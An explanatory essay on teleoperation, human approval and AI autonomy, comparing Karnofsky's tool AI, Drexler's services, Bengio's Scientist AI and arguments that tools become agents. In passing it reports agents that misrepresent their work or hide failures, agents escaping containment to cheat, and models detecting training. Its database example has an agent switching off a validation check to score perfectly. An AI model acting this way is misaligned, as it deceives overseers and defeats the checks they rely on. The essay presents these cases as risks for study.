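# Teleoperation and human-in-the-loop control as an alternative to autonomous AI agents

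## Remote control, approval, supervision and autonomy

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance and decides its movements as it works. Engineers developed it for places that people cannot enter safely or cheaply, such as the deep sea, orbit, and the shielded rooms, called hot cells, where laboratories handle radioactive material. Some people think artificial intelligence should follow a similar pattern. An AI system that can plan a task can often carry it out too, but they believe the builders of powerful systems should leave that step to people, so that the system acts only on a person's command or approval. An AI that works under this rule is a directed tool. The alternative is an agent, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without approval of each one.

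Several arrangements lie between a remote-controlled arm and an autonomous agent. People who debate them often use one phrase for two different things, so the terms need care.

### From remote arms to supervised machines

In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan defines teleoperation as extending a person's sensing and manipulation to a remote place. The classic device is the master-slave manipulator, now often called a leader-follower manipulator, which has two linked arms. The operator moves one arm, and the remote arm copies its motion. Raymond Goertz developed the first modern versions at Argonne National Laboratory in about 1945.

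In supervisory control, a person sets goals and watches while the machine carries out the steps itself. Suppose an operator has to remove a nut from a bolt inside a hot cell. With a master-slave arm, she closes her hand, turns her wrist, pulls, feels that the nut still holds, and turns again. With supervisory control, she stores the routine in a computer (grip, turn half a circle, pull gently, repeat for as long as the nut resists), presses a button, and watches, ready to take over. Sheridan compares this to the relation between a human supervisor and a subordinate, in which the supervisor gives goals, plans and constraints and the subordinate reports progress and difficulty. He adds that the subordinate need not be far away.

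Delay was one reason for the change. Akin, Howard and Oliveira (1983), in *Human Factors in Space Telepresence*, put the round trip of a signal between the ground and a manipulator in Earth orbit at half a second to two seconds. An operator who sees results that late has to stop and wait after each movement. A stored routine removes most of the waiting. According to Sheridan, it also helps when there is no delay, because a machine on the spot can react to a slipping object faster than a distant person can.

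The person's work changes too. In *Human factors in telemanipulation*, a review of experience at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Draper lists five tasks that the user of such a system performs in varying proportions: programming the machine with symbols, teaching it by example, controlling it by hand, commanding it to run a routine it already has, and monitoring. Somebody who tells the machine to replace module number 10 and then watches the screen is commanding and monitoring, but no longer controlling it by hand, at least until something goes wrong.

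### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must decide or approve before the system acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting, and a person watches and can stop it. The clearest statement of this difference comes from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, calls a weapon "in the loop" if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, and "on the loop" if it can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon that needs no human input is "out of the loop". The US Air Force, in a passage the report quotes, expected people to move increasingly from being in the loop to being on it, as monitors.

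Human Rights Watch also treats a supervised weapon as out of the loop if the supervision is so limited that it hardly counts. This seems right. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, recommends a response and waits for an operator's command, but the operator has to give the command almost at once for the interception to work. A person formally makes the decision but may contribute little to it in the time available. The point also applies to systems other than weapons.

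*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop", as used in AI, to three traditions. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, human feedback trains the system. The user of a present-day AI agent may have all three roles while also doing their own work.

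Tool AI computes and shows answers or plans but leaves every action to people. The online forum LessWrong credits the term to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user.

### Ten levels, and why one number is too few

All these arrangements blend into one another. Akin and colleagues describe remote tools as a continuum from hand tools through powered tools and master-slave arms to a semi-autonomous robot under loose human supervision. The best-known attempt to divide such a continuum into steps is an earlier one, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). It sets out ten levels of autonomy, each dividing the deciding and acting differently between person and machine. The original table ran to three pages, and later writers condensed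 it. The wording below follows *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard. The right-hand column adds what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the machine does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | Nothing happens |
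| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out an action if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The machine acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The machine acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The machine acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it judges this necessary | The machine acts |
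| 10 | Acts without human intervention | The machine acts |

A plain master-slave arm belongs at level 1. Google Maps moves between levels 2 and 4, depending on how many routes it shows. An AI that asks for approval before each command is at level 5, the highest level a directed tool can reach, because from level 6 upwards the system can act without a person's explicit approval. A system with a human on the loop belongs at level 6 or 7. At levels 8 and 9, a person might still be able to stop the machine but may never learn of a reason to do so.

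The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that Sheridan and Verplank intended the scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never meant to tell designers which level to choose. Others have still drawn such advice from it. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred action (level 4). This would exclude a machine that asks for approval and then acts (level 5).

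A single number for a machine's level of autonomy also leaves out which tasks are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes types of automation as well as levels. A machine may gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out, and it may be highly automated in one of these tasks and not at all in another. For example, South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, which Human Rights Watch describes, detects people in the Demilitarized Zone by heat and motion, at up to two miles in daylight, and alerts a command centre. It does this without human help but cannot fire without a human command. An engineering journal reported that the robot also has an automatic mode in which it can make that decision itself. Changing a setting may therefore be enough to make the robot highly autonomous in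 acting as well as in sensing.

Tool AI is automated just as unevenly. It may gather and analyse information and make choices better than any person could, yet take no action itself. The master-slave arm does not gather, analyse or choose, and only copies its operator's movements.

### Judgement, reach and permission

In teleoperation, a person decides what to do and a machine carries it out at a distance, whereas in tool AI the machine works out what to do and a person approves it. The comparison is attractive because both require a person's go-ahead before anything happens, but deciding on an action is different work from approving one.

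Draper writes that in telemanipulation the user asks the machine to "mimic his actions, rather than act on his decisions". He distinguishes these machines from robots because they combine human senses and problem-solving with a machine that can survive where people cannot, or that is expendable. In a passage that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, Karnofsky gives a contrasting example, Google Maps, which he grants is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes. The user consults it for that reason.

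Remote control and approval also fail in different ways. Draper models the remote operator as someone in a continuous loop, who acts, sees what has changed, and acts again until the scene looks as it should. Problems arise when feedback arrives late, the view does not line up with the movement, or a television picture loses detail. These are all faults in the channel between a judgement and its execution, and the operator can often notice them because she knows what she was trying to do. An approver may receive a bad proposal even when the channel works perfectly. She has no plan of her own to compare it with unless she works the problem out herself, and if she does that every time, the machine saves her little work.

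Evidence about remote control does not automatically carry over to approval. Suppose that operators of remote arms have worked for decades with few serious accidents. That would show that people who decide each movement can work safely through a machine. To conclude that people who approve an AI's proposals would be equally safe, we would also have to assume that approving a step takes enough of the same understanding as devising it.

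For some tasks, it is plausible that a person can catch a machine's mistakes. A driver who knows the city will notice a route that sends her over a closed bridge, and many answers are easier to check than to find. For other tasks, there are reasons to doubt it. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. They can also stop paying attention when they must approve many requests that are nearly all harmless, which is called approval fatigue. Neither problem much affects an operator whose machine makes no suggestions or requests.

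Some lessons from remote operation should still apply to approval, because the remote operator and the approver both depend on what a display shows them, and both cost money for every hour a machine waits on them. Experience with remote machines may therefore be a good guide to the effects of poor displays and to how long employers keep paying for a person in the loop, but a much weaker guide to whether that person would catch a machine's mistake.

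### One task under four arrangements

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The old database has a column for consent to advertising, with the values yes, no and blank, where blank means that nobody asked the customer. The new database accepts only yes or no, so each blank has to become one or the other. If the blanks become yes, the company will send advertising to people who never agreed to it.

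In the nearest equivalent of teleoperation, an engineer types each command herself. She makes every decision and can stop the work by taking her hands off the keyboard. She has to understand both databases and the company's rules on consent. Because she has to write the conversion herself, she will very probably run into the blanks and have to decide what to do about them, though she may still choose badly.

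With approval, an AI proposes each command and the engineer decides whether to allow it. She has as much power to stop the work as before, because she can refuse any command, and nothing runs if she goes home. She no longer needs to know how to write the command that turns every blank into a yes, but she does need to see what is wrong with it. That can be hard, since the command may be short, correct in form and the fortieth request of the afternoon, with nothing on the screen about advertising. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an approver must assess each decision as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended outcomes, and keep in mind the agent's plan, current state and past actions.

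The engineer might prefer to approve a ten-step plan and then watch the AI carry it out. The AI decides the details, so she is in the loop for the plan and on the loop for the commands. The plan will include a line such as "Convert the consent column", but it probably won't cover how to treat the blanks. She can interrupt at any moment, but stopping midway may leave some customers in one database and some in the other, and it won't restore a table that the AI has already deleted. So she has to know what a run looks like when it is going well, which steps she can undo, and whether to believe the progress reports. Mitchell and colleagues point to research on agents that misrepresent the output of the software they use, or report on their work in ways that conceal failures.

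Finally, the engineer could give the AI only the goal of having the records in the new database by Monday. The AI then decides the plan and the commands, and perhaps some matters that nobody raised, such as whether to switch off a check that keeps rejecting incomplete records. Anyone who controls its access to the company's systems can cut it off if they learn in time that they should. The engineer can apply her understanding only when she words the goal and when she inspects the result. If she thinks of the blanks, she can write a rule about them beforehand or look for them afterwards. If she does not, she may see that the two databases hold the same number of records and delete the old one.

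### Three positions

People disagree about which of these arrangements powerful AI should have, and which it will end up with. Advocates of directed tools want powerful AI to act only on people's commands and approvals, because they think its answers and plans would provide much of the benefit without much of the danger of letting it act alone. Their critics expect agents to replace directed tools, a view argued in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Supporters of supervised autonomy would let the AI carry out the steps itself, within limits that a person sets, while someone watches and can step in.

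## The case for keeping powerful AI a directed tool

The best-known version of this case grew out of a charity evaluation. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky was considering whether GiveWell should recommend the Singularity Institute, which studied how to build a "Friendly" AI, a superintelligent agent whose goals matched human interests closely enough that people could safely let it act. He discussed his doubts with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute's work, and the two later released a record of their phone call and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

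Karnofsky did not think anybody could design such goals reliably. In a May 2012 essay, he asked readers to suppose that the institute had a formal argument for its agent's safety, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90% once somebody switched the agent on. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody gets feedback along the way. An AI that reports its conclusions and then stops lets people examine each one before anyone acts on it.

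### A report in place of an action

For Tallinn, Karnofsky sketched the program he had in mind in a few lines of pseudocode. It turns the user's request into a scoring rule. Then it goes through a fixed list of possible actions, predicts what would happen if somebody took each one, scores the predicted outcome, and keeps the action with the highest score. With A for the list of actions, D for the data, f for the prediction and U for the scoring rule, the program finds

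a* = the action a in A that maximises U(f(a, D))

and its last line reports a* to the user. If a programmer changes that line from "report" to "execute", the tool becomes an agent.

In the 2012 essay, Karnofsky describes an agent and a tool that both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored highly.

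The user therefore sees the plan and its probable results while she can still reject it. Karnofsky also thinks she has no reason to suspect that the summary is deceptive. Google Maps ranks routes, but it contains no instruction to get the driver to take the best one, so no part of it would produce a misleading display to influence the driver. He calls it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something. It may still misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first.

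All this works only if programmers can separate the calculation from the action. Karnofsky observes that most software already allows this. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with a score for each. He also suspects, though he is "not highly confident", that intelligence itself involves scoring several possible actions before carrying out any. He told Tallinn that people can estimate the consequences of an action without performing it.

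A tool might have to act to produce an answer, for example by collecting more data. Karnofsky's tool instead takes its data as fixed and recommends what else to collect. Once people know that this works as intended in a particular domain, they can let the tool proceed there without their review. Similarly, he suggests that people could run a tool through a process that improves its code for a set number of rounds and then stops, leaving them with a new tool. Both approaches allow a tool to do more than display results, as long as people have decided beforehand what it may do by itself.

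Tallinn replied that the arrangement would be unstable because anybody could write a simple "master" program that repeatedly asks the tool for the best next action and carries it out. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, but he worried less about a runaway program than about a greedy owner who could ask the tool how to take over the world and follow its instructions. He thought the tool would be safe with a well-intentioned user who let other people place checks on them.

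If Karnofsky is right, his design removes the danger of an AI with bad goals, but not the danger of a person with bad goals using it as a superhuman adviser. Critics add that competition would push even careful owners to let the tool act directly in the world.

The claim that calculation can be separated from action has held up well in one respect. A present-day language model produces text, which ordinary software around it either displays or runs as a command, and a company can leave out the software that runs commands. Karnofsky's confidence that nothing in the calculation would mislead the user is harder to apply to these models. In 2011 he imagined that people would work out how human prediction operates and program it into better hardware, so they would know what the program computes. But nobody writes the rules inside a trained neural network. Tallinn had already called the prediction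 function "a rug" that hid all the potential problems, and Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, thought the summary could also hide dangers.

### Many services and no central agent

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general intelligence can take the form of a large collection of services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design, rather than a single mind with goals of its own. Each service performs a task for somebody, much as Google Maps plans routes. The collection becomes general once it includes the service of developing new services, because a customer who needs something that no existing service provides can then order a new one.

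Drexler uses translation as his example of a service that could be both superhuman and safe. To translate a chemistry textbook or a philosophical essay well, a system might need deep knowledge of many subjects. But each job begins when text goes in and ends when the translation comes out. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, they push it to use its computation only for translating, so it could know a great deal about the world without making plans for it.

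The more surprising part of his argument concerns AI that improves AI. Writers on superintelligence had often imagined an agent that rewrites its own code and becomes more capable with each round. Drexler reaches rapid improvement by a different route:

- Advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks.
- The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
- So advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up AI research, including the research that produces further advances.

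No step requires an agent that modifies itself. In 2019 Drexler pointed to programs that already searched for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define the search space. He also sees a practical advantage in keeping development separate from use. Developers can test a stable product extensively before releasing it, and a translation system does not need to include the tools for building new AI.

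If the first premise is true, this shows that AI could improve quickly without a self-modifying agent, but not that developers would do without one. Drexler's model could still be good advice, but he also meant it partly as a description of where AI was heading, and as a description it has been less accurate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues observed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the leading companies increasingly focus on generalist agents that would plan and act across almost all the tasks people perform.

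Drexler's advice is more permissive than Karnofsky's. He counts agents among the products that services can deliver, so long as the agents are stable and built for particular tasks, like the software that guides self-driving cars. He also doesn't ask people to approve every step. He thinks they can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fast inner cycle, without taking part in the research itself. He expects people to keep the strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed, because a system that could make an excellent decision could suggest excellent options instead. Many of his services would act without a person's explicit approval, which puts them above level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and outside the strict idea of a directed tool.

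He also admits that such services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. He leaves open under what conditions a network of individually harmless services might begin to behave like one agent.

### A predictor with no stake in its predictions

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, starts from the problem Tallinn raised about the prediction function, that goals might form inside the calculation although nobody put them there. Bengio and colleagues trace this danger to how developers train current models. A model first learns to imitate text written by people, who want to survive and get their way, and who sometimes lie. Developers then reward it for achieving goals or for giving answers that people approve of. Either stage could produce a system that pursues its own goals. In 2026, agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated cyber attacks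 that nobody had specified. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* places these incidents in a longer history of such misalignment.

The proposed remedy, called Scientist AI, has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both assign probabilities to their outputs, so when several theories fit the evidence, the answer reflects the disagreement between them. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system could understand agents without being an agent itself, just as it could predict that a gambler will lie without lying. It could advise human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers build more capable AI safely.

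Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop Scientist AI. In a non-technical overview, LawZero analyses agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are a system's means of affecting the world. It plans to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Karnofsky's tool limits affordances, because it can only report. Scientist AI is also meant to prevent goals from forming.

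*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the training, starting with the data. If a newspaper quotes a factory owner as saying that the river is clean, a model that learns by imitation learns to produce sentences like the owner's. In the new scheme, the training data record that the owner made this claim, along with the date and the newspaper. "The river is clean" is a separate statement whose truth is unknown, and the system has to estimate its probability from everything else it has learnt, including what factory owners tend to say about rivers. The data state something as fact only if it is, for example, a direct measurement or a proven theorem. This lets the system treat people's goals and opinions as evidence to explain, without adopting them.

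Next, developers train a predictor, Q, to estimate how probable a statement y is in a context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from some prior beliefs, P₀, and taking all n items of the data, Dₙ, into account:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The predictor can answer immediately, as a person does by intuition, or it can use a second model, the Explainer. The Explainer generates relevant intermediate statements, the predictor evaluates whether they are true, and the system averages over several such lines of argument. For a mathematical conjecture, a proof sketch can justify much more confidence than a first impression, and the user can also read the sketch.

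The authors' most important rule is that training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, a property they call consequence invariance. For example, a system that publishes election forecasts and earns a reward whenever they come true could learn to publish forecasts that move voters, because those are more likely to come true. Training only on a fixed set of past data does not teach this. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues had suggested that, as a further safeguard after training, people could ask what would happen in an imagined world where the AI did not exist or did not affect anything.

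Finally, separate code decides what to do with each answer, using the predictor as a guardrail for its own output. The code compares the predictor's estimated chance of harm if the system answers with the chance if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by more than a threshold. For example, if the chance of harm is 0.1% with silence and 1% with an answer, the log-odds rise from about −6.9 to −4.6. This increase of 2.3 exceeds a threshold of 1, so a system with that threshold would not answer.

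Bengio and colleagues derive a theorem from this design that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Intuitively, a serious harm could get past the guardrail only if the predictor understated the risk on many questions in a coordinated way. If that took fifty understatements, and each error was independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the probability that all fifty errors would be understatements is 1 in 2⁵⁰, which is less than one in a quadrillion. The theorem is more general than this simplified calculation, but it also assumes that dangerous patterns are rare to begin with and that training does not favour them.

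I find the second of these conditions the more doubtful.

Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If the network represented one kind of harm badly, it could understate the risk on all fifty questions, even without a goal of doing so or any reward for it in training. Bengio and colleagues reply that any such link between training and danger would be accidental and very unlikely. That is plausible, but only experiments on real systems can settle it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed some experiments.

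The theorem also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems that somebody builds on top of the predictor. It measures safety against what the data support, so it can miss a hazard that the data do not reveal. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but they do not provide a finished algorithm for it. Since nearly everything else depends on this step, it may be the hardest part to build.

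### What LawZero has built

By late 2026 LawZero had published the design and the safety argument but had not demonstrated a working product. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to show its first products in 2027 and that it launched with $40 million from philanthropists. In July the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) intends to use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

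LawZero has also experimented on other developers' models. In one experiment, its researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers suggest that a model might use such signals to detect that it is in training. This result supports the worry about current models, but it is not evidence that the alternative works.

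The first planned use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for agents such as Anthropic's Claude. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if the risk is too high. This is a sensible use of an honest predictor, but the combined system is not a directed tool, even though the predictor is, because the agent acts whenever the predictor allows it, without waiting for a person. LawZero also says its current research includes agentic extensions of the predictor.

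### Giving up control by degrees

Other advocates pay less attention to what happens inside a model and more to what people let it control. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, divide systems into five levels according to how much of a program's course the model decides:

| System | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
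| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything |
| Router | Which of the prepared paths to take | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Which functions the system may perform |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

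The code samples that accompany the levels fit Karnofsky's distinction. At the lowest level the program prints the model's output, and at the highest it executes code the model has written. But unlike Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this one doesn't measure how much control a human keeps. A multi-step agent could run unattended, or it could stop for approval before calling each function, in which case it would still be a directed tool.

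Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about AI agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They sorted the claimed benefits and risks under fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, and considered how each would change as a system became more autonomous. They conclude that the more control a user gives up, the more risks arise.

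The reasoning is easiest to follow for accuracy and security. When a simple processor makes a mistake, it produces a wrong sentence that somebody may notice. A system that calls tools may choose the wrong one, and a multi-step agent may base its next steps on the error. As for security, developers of systems at the first four levels control the code the model can reach, so they can, for instance, block communication with outsiders. A model that writes and runs new code may open a route they did not foresee.

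Mitchell and colleagues support their case for human control with a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good argument for a human check before an irreversible act, though the check worked because people had other instruments to consult.

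The analysis gives reasons to expect more risk at higher levels of autonomy but does not measure how much more. It also finds that some benefits, such as assistance and efficiency, can increase with autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit. The boundary of full autonomy is also unclear. The table would count any model that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous, while the text reserves the term for systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". A coding assistant confined to a test environment would therefore be fully autonomous under the table's definition but not under the text's.

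Mitchell and colleagues reject only the highest level of autonomy. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control, and would accept many that act without a person approving each step.

### Tele-bots in place of teammates

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman comes closest to proposing literal teleoperation. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022) he objects to the popular idea of AI as a teammate, because it suggests that a machine can share responsibility as a colleague does. He proposes "tele-bots", machines that extend what a person can do while the person stays in charge. His model is the surgical robot, which lets a surgeon at a console operate instruments inside the patient. For overseeing many machines at once, he recommends control centres where operators watch displays and intervene when needed.

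Shneiderman also rejects the assumption, which he finds in scales such as Sheridan and Verplank's, that more automation must mean less human control. He wants designers to aim for high levels of both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment.

The camera example shows that this is possible when the machine and the person do different jobs. It is less clear that this works when both do the same job. If an AI steadies a surgeon's hand and also chooses the treatment, the surgeon loses some control over the treatment, even if she can refuse it. Shneiderman's surgical example is therefore stronger support for machines that carry out a person's decisions than for machines that make proposals for a person to approve.

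### Who acts, who plans, and what goes on inside

None of these writers wants a single AI that pursues open-ended goals and has the power to act on them without being asked. They disagree about how much autonomy short of that is acceptable.

| Version | Who acts | Who plans | Is goal-seeking allowed inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | People | The AI, on request | No, only the scoring of options |
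| Drexler | People and bounded services | Services propose, and people choose the strategy | Yes, within bounded tasks |
| Bengio and colleagues | People, or agents behind a guardrail | People or separate systems, with the AI's predictions | Not in the predictor |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The AI, under some human control | People and the AI | Yes, short of full autonomy |
| Shneiderman | A person, through the machine | Mainly the person | Not as a partner with aims of its own |

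The versions can therefore fail for different reasons. Shneiderman's needs a person skilled enough to do the work, and Drexler's needs tasks that stay within their bounds. Karnofsky's and Bengio's depend less on the person's skill and more on the machine.

In the earlier example, an engineer is asked to approve a command that changes every blank answer about consent to advertising to a yes. Karnofsky's tool would show her the likely consequences beside the command, and Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the company would write to people who had never agreed. Either would help her more than a bare request for approval. She could then make a good decision without understanding the command if the forecast was honest and complete, but she would have little way to check that herself.

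## The case that directed tools give way to agents

Karnofsky thought people could get most of what they wanted from an AI that reports its recommendations without acting on them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives two reasons to doubt this. An AI that acts is worth more to its owner than one that only advises, and an AI that can choose actions also becomes better at giving advice. If the first claim is true, people who insist on tools lose time and money, and if the second is also true, their tools will give them worse answers than an agent would.

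### What the human step costs

Gwern argues on economic grounds that customers accept advice as a substitute until a machine can do the whole job. Most people who use driving directions, for example, just want to get to their destination, preferably without driving.

YouTube is one of his examples. It used to choose recommendations by predicting which video a user would watch next. Its engineers then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, to account for what happened after each recommendation. According to the lead developer, this was the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, partly because the system could lead users towards something new. The system still only makes suggestions, since the viewer clicks on each video. But Karnofsky had valued tools because they contain no instruction to influence the user, and YouTube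 improved its recommendations by adding something close to such an instruction.

The essay's other economic point is about speed. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes in which only one part gets faster. If people account for a share h of the original time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. However large s becomes, this cannot exceed 1/h.

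Suppose a task takes 60 minutes, and for 6 of them a person reads and approves the machine's work. If the machine becomes 10 times faster, its 54 minutes shrink to 5.4 and the task takes 11.4 minutes, which is 5.3 times faster. Even an infinitely fast machine would leave the person's 6 minutes, so the task can never become more than 10 times faster.

| Speed of the machine's part | Time for the whole task | Overall speed-up | Further speed-up from removing the person |
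|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 60 minutes | None | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 11.4 minutes | 5.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 6.5 minutes | 9.2 times | 12 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 6.1 minutes | 9.9 times | 112 times |

The last column shows why Gwern expects growing pressure to remove the person. At first, removing her saves a tenth of the time, and few owners would take much risk for that. Once the machine is 100 times faster, removing her saves over 90% of the time, because she still takes 6 minutes.

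This ceiling applies to a single task from start to finish. One person who spends 6 minutes on each approval can handle ten tasks an hour, and ten people can handle a hundred. For unrelated insurance claims, then, human approval adds to the wage bill but doesn't limit how many claims the company can process. The ceiling matters when each step has to wait for the one before. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where if a person caused half the delay in each decision, improving the program could never make trading more than twice as fast.

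The calculation also treats the 6 minutes as fixed. A clearer display might cut them to 2, which would raise the ceiling from 10 times to 30. But a faster machine may produce more for the person to read.

### How many machines one person can direct

When tasks can run side by side, an employer will care more about how many machines each person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number fan-out. They estimate it from a robot's neglect time, which is how long it can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and the time a person needs for each interaction with it:

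fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

For example, if a search robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of instruction, one operator can run 10/2 + 1 = 6 robots. While she instructs one of them, the other five keep working, and she gets back to each just as its 10 minutes run out.

A teleoperated arm has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about 1. If an AI works for 30 seconds between requests and each request takes a person 15 seconds to judge, its fan-out is 3. If it worked for an hour and then needed 5 minutes of review, one person could run 13. An employer therefore saves a lot of money by letting people approve whole plans instead of single commands.

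A better interface can also raise the fan-out. In the search example, halving the interaction time raises it from 6 to 11, exactly as doubling the neglect time does. Olsen and Goodrich were more interested in the interface. They described fully autonomous robots as an "ultimately marginal goal" and wanted machines that made better use of human attention. But a person can only read and think so fast, while neglect time has no obvious upper limit, so autonomy has more room to improve in the long run.

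The formula is only a rough guide to staffing. Olsen and Goodrich note that interactions take longer as robots are added, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing, and that extra robots are useless if there are only two targets to find. The formula can also be too pessimistic. In the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, the largest team a person could manage always equalled or exceeded the fan-out estimate.

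### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

In his second, more ambitious argument, Gwern defines actions to include almost any choice that affects how well a system performs, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to keep computing, which examples to train on, or what to look up. He argues that systems which make these choices well get better results from less data and computation.

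Active learning, in which a program chooses its own data, shows how large the gain can be. Suppose a chemist wants to locate the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If she spaces her tests evenly, she needs about a thousand. A program that chooses each test after seeing the last result can try the midpoint, rule out half the range, and repeat. It needs ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In the general form that Gwern cites, the number of samples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε).

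He also points to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. It first reached a professional level by learning to predict human players' moves. It became superhuman only by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained. Programs that learn only from experts' games can fail badly against strategies so poor that no expert would try them. A tool may therefore be safe because it never acts, but still give foolish advice in unusual situations.

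These gains are real, but most of them don't require the kind of agent that worries Karnofsky. A program that decides which part of an image to examine doesn't affect the outside world, and its final output can still be a report. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer before anybody relied on it. Karnofsky's plan to improve a tool over a set number of rounds allows this sort of training.

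The argument is stronger when the useful action lies outside the computer, as with an experiment. Even then, the chemist could run the ten tests herself as the program selects them, and it would get the same information. But she could not keep up if it needed ten thousand. Much of the intelligence argument is therefore the bottleneck argument again, because leaving actions to people slows a tool down, and on a long enough task the delay means a worse answer.

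Gwern would object to the line between inside and outside. Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, gives directions that many drivers follow. Their journeys change the traffic and supply new data, and Gwern assumes that Google constantly experiments on its users to increase usage and revenue. He calls the result a "secret agent". That fairly describes a company pursuing revenue through a program, but any driver can still ignore the route, which is the freedom Karnofsky wanted to protect.

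### The short proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and then it behaves exactly like a tool. Where acting doesn't help, it does as well as the tool, and where acting helps, it does better. If T is the set of things a tool can do, A is the larger set open to an agent, and V is the value of the outcome, then

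max V over A ≥ max V over T

because everything in T is also in A.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Gwern himself says that a real agent satisfies the inequality only if it has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead to benefit from its exploration.

The proof also assumes that both systems pursue V, the thing their owner actually values. If a system maximises a flawed measure instead, extra options can make the true outcome worse. Suppose a company judges the transfer of its customer records by how few of them the new database rejects. An AI that can only propose commands has to find a way to repair the incomplete records, or suggest switching off the check that rejects them, which the engineer can refuse. An agent can switch off the check itself and get a perfect score while leaving the company with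 incomplete records in its database.

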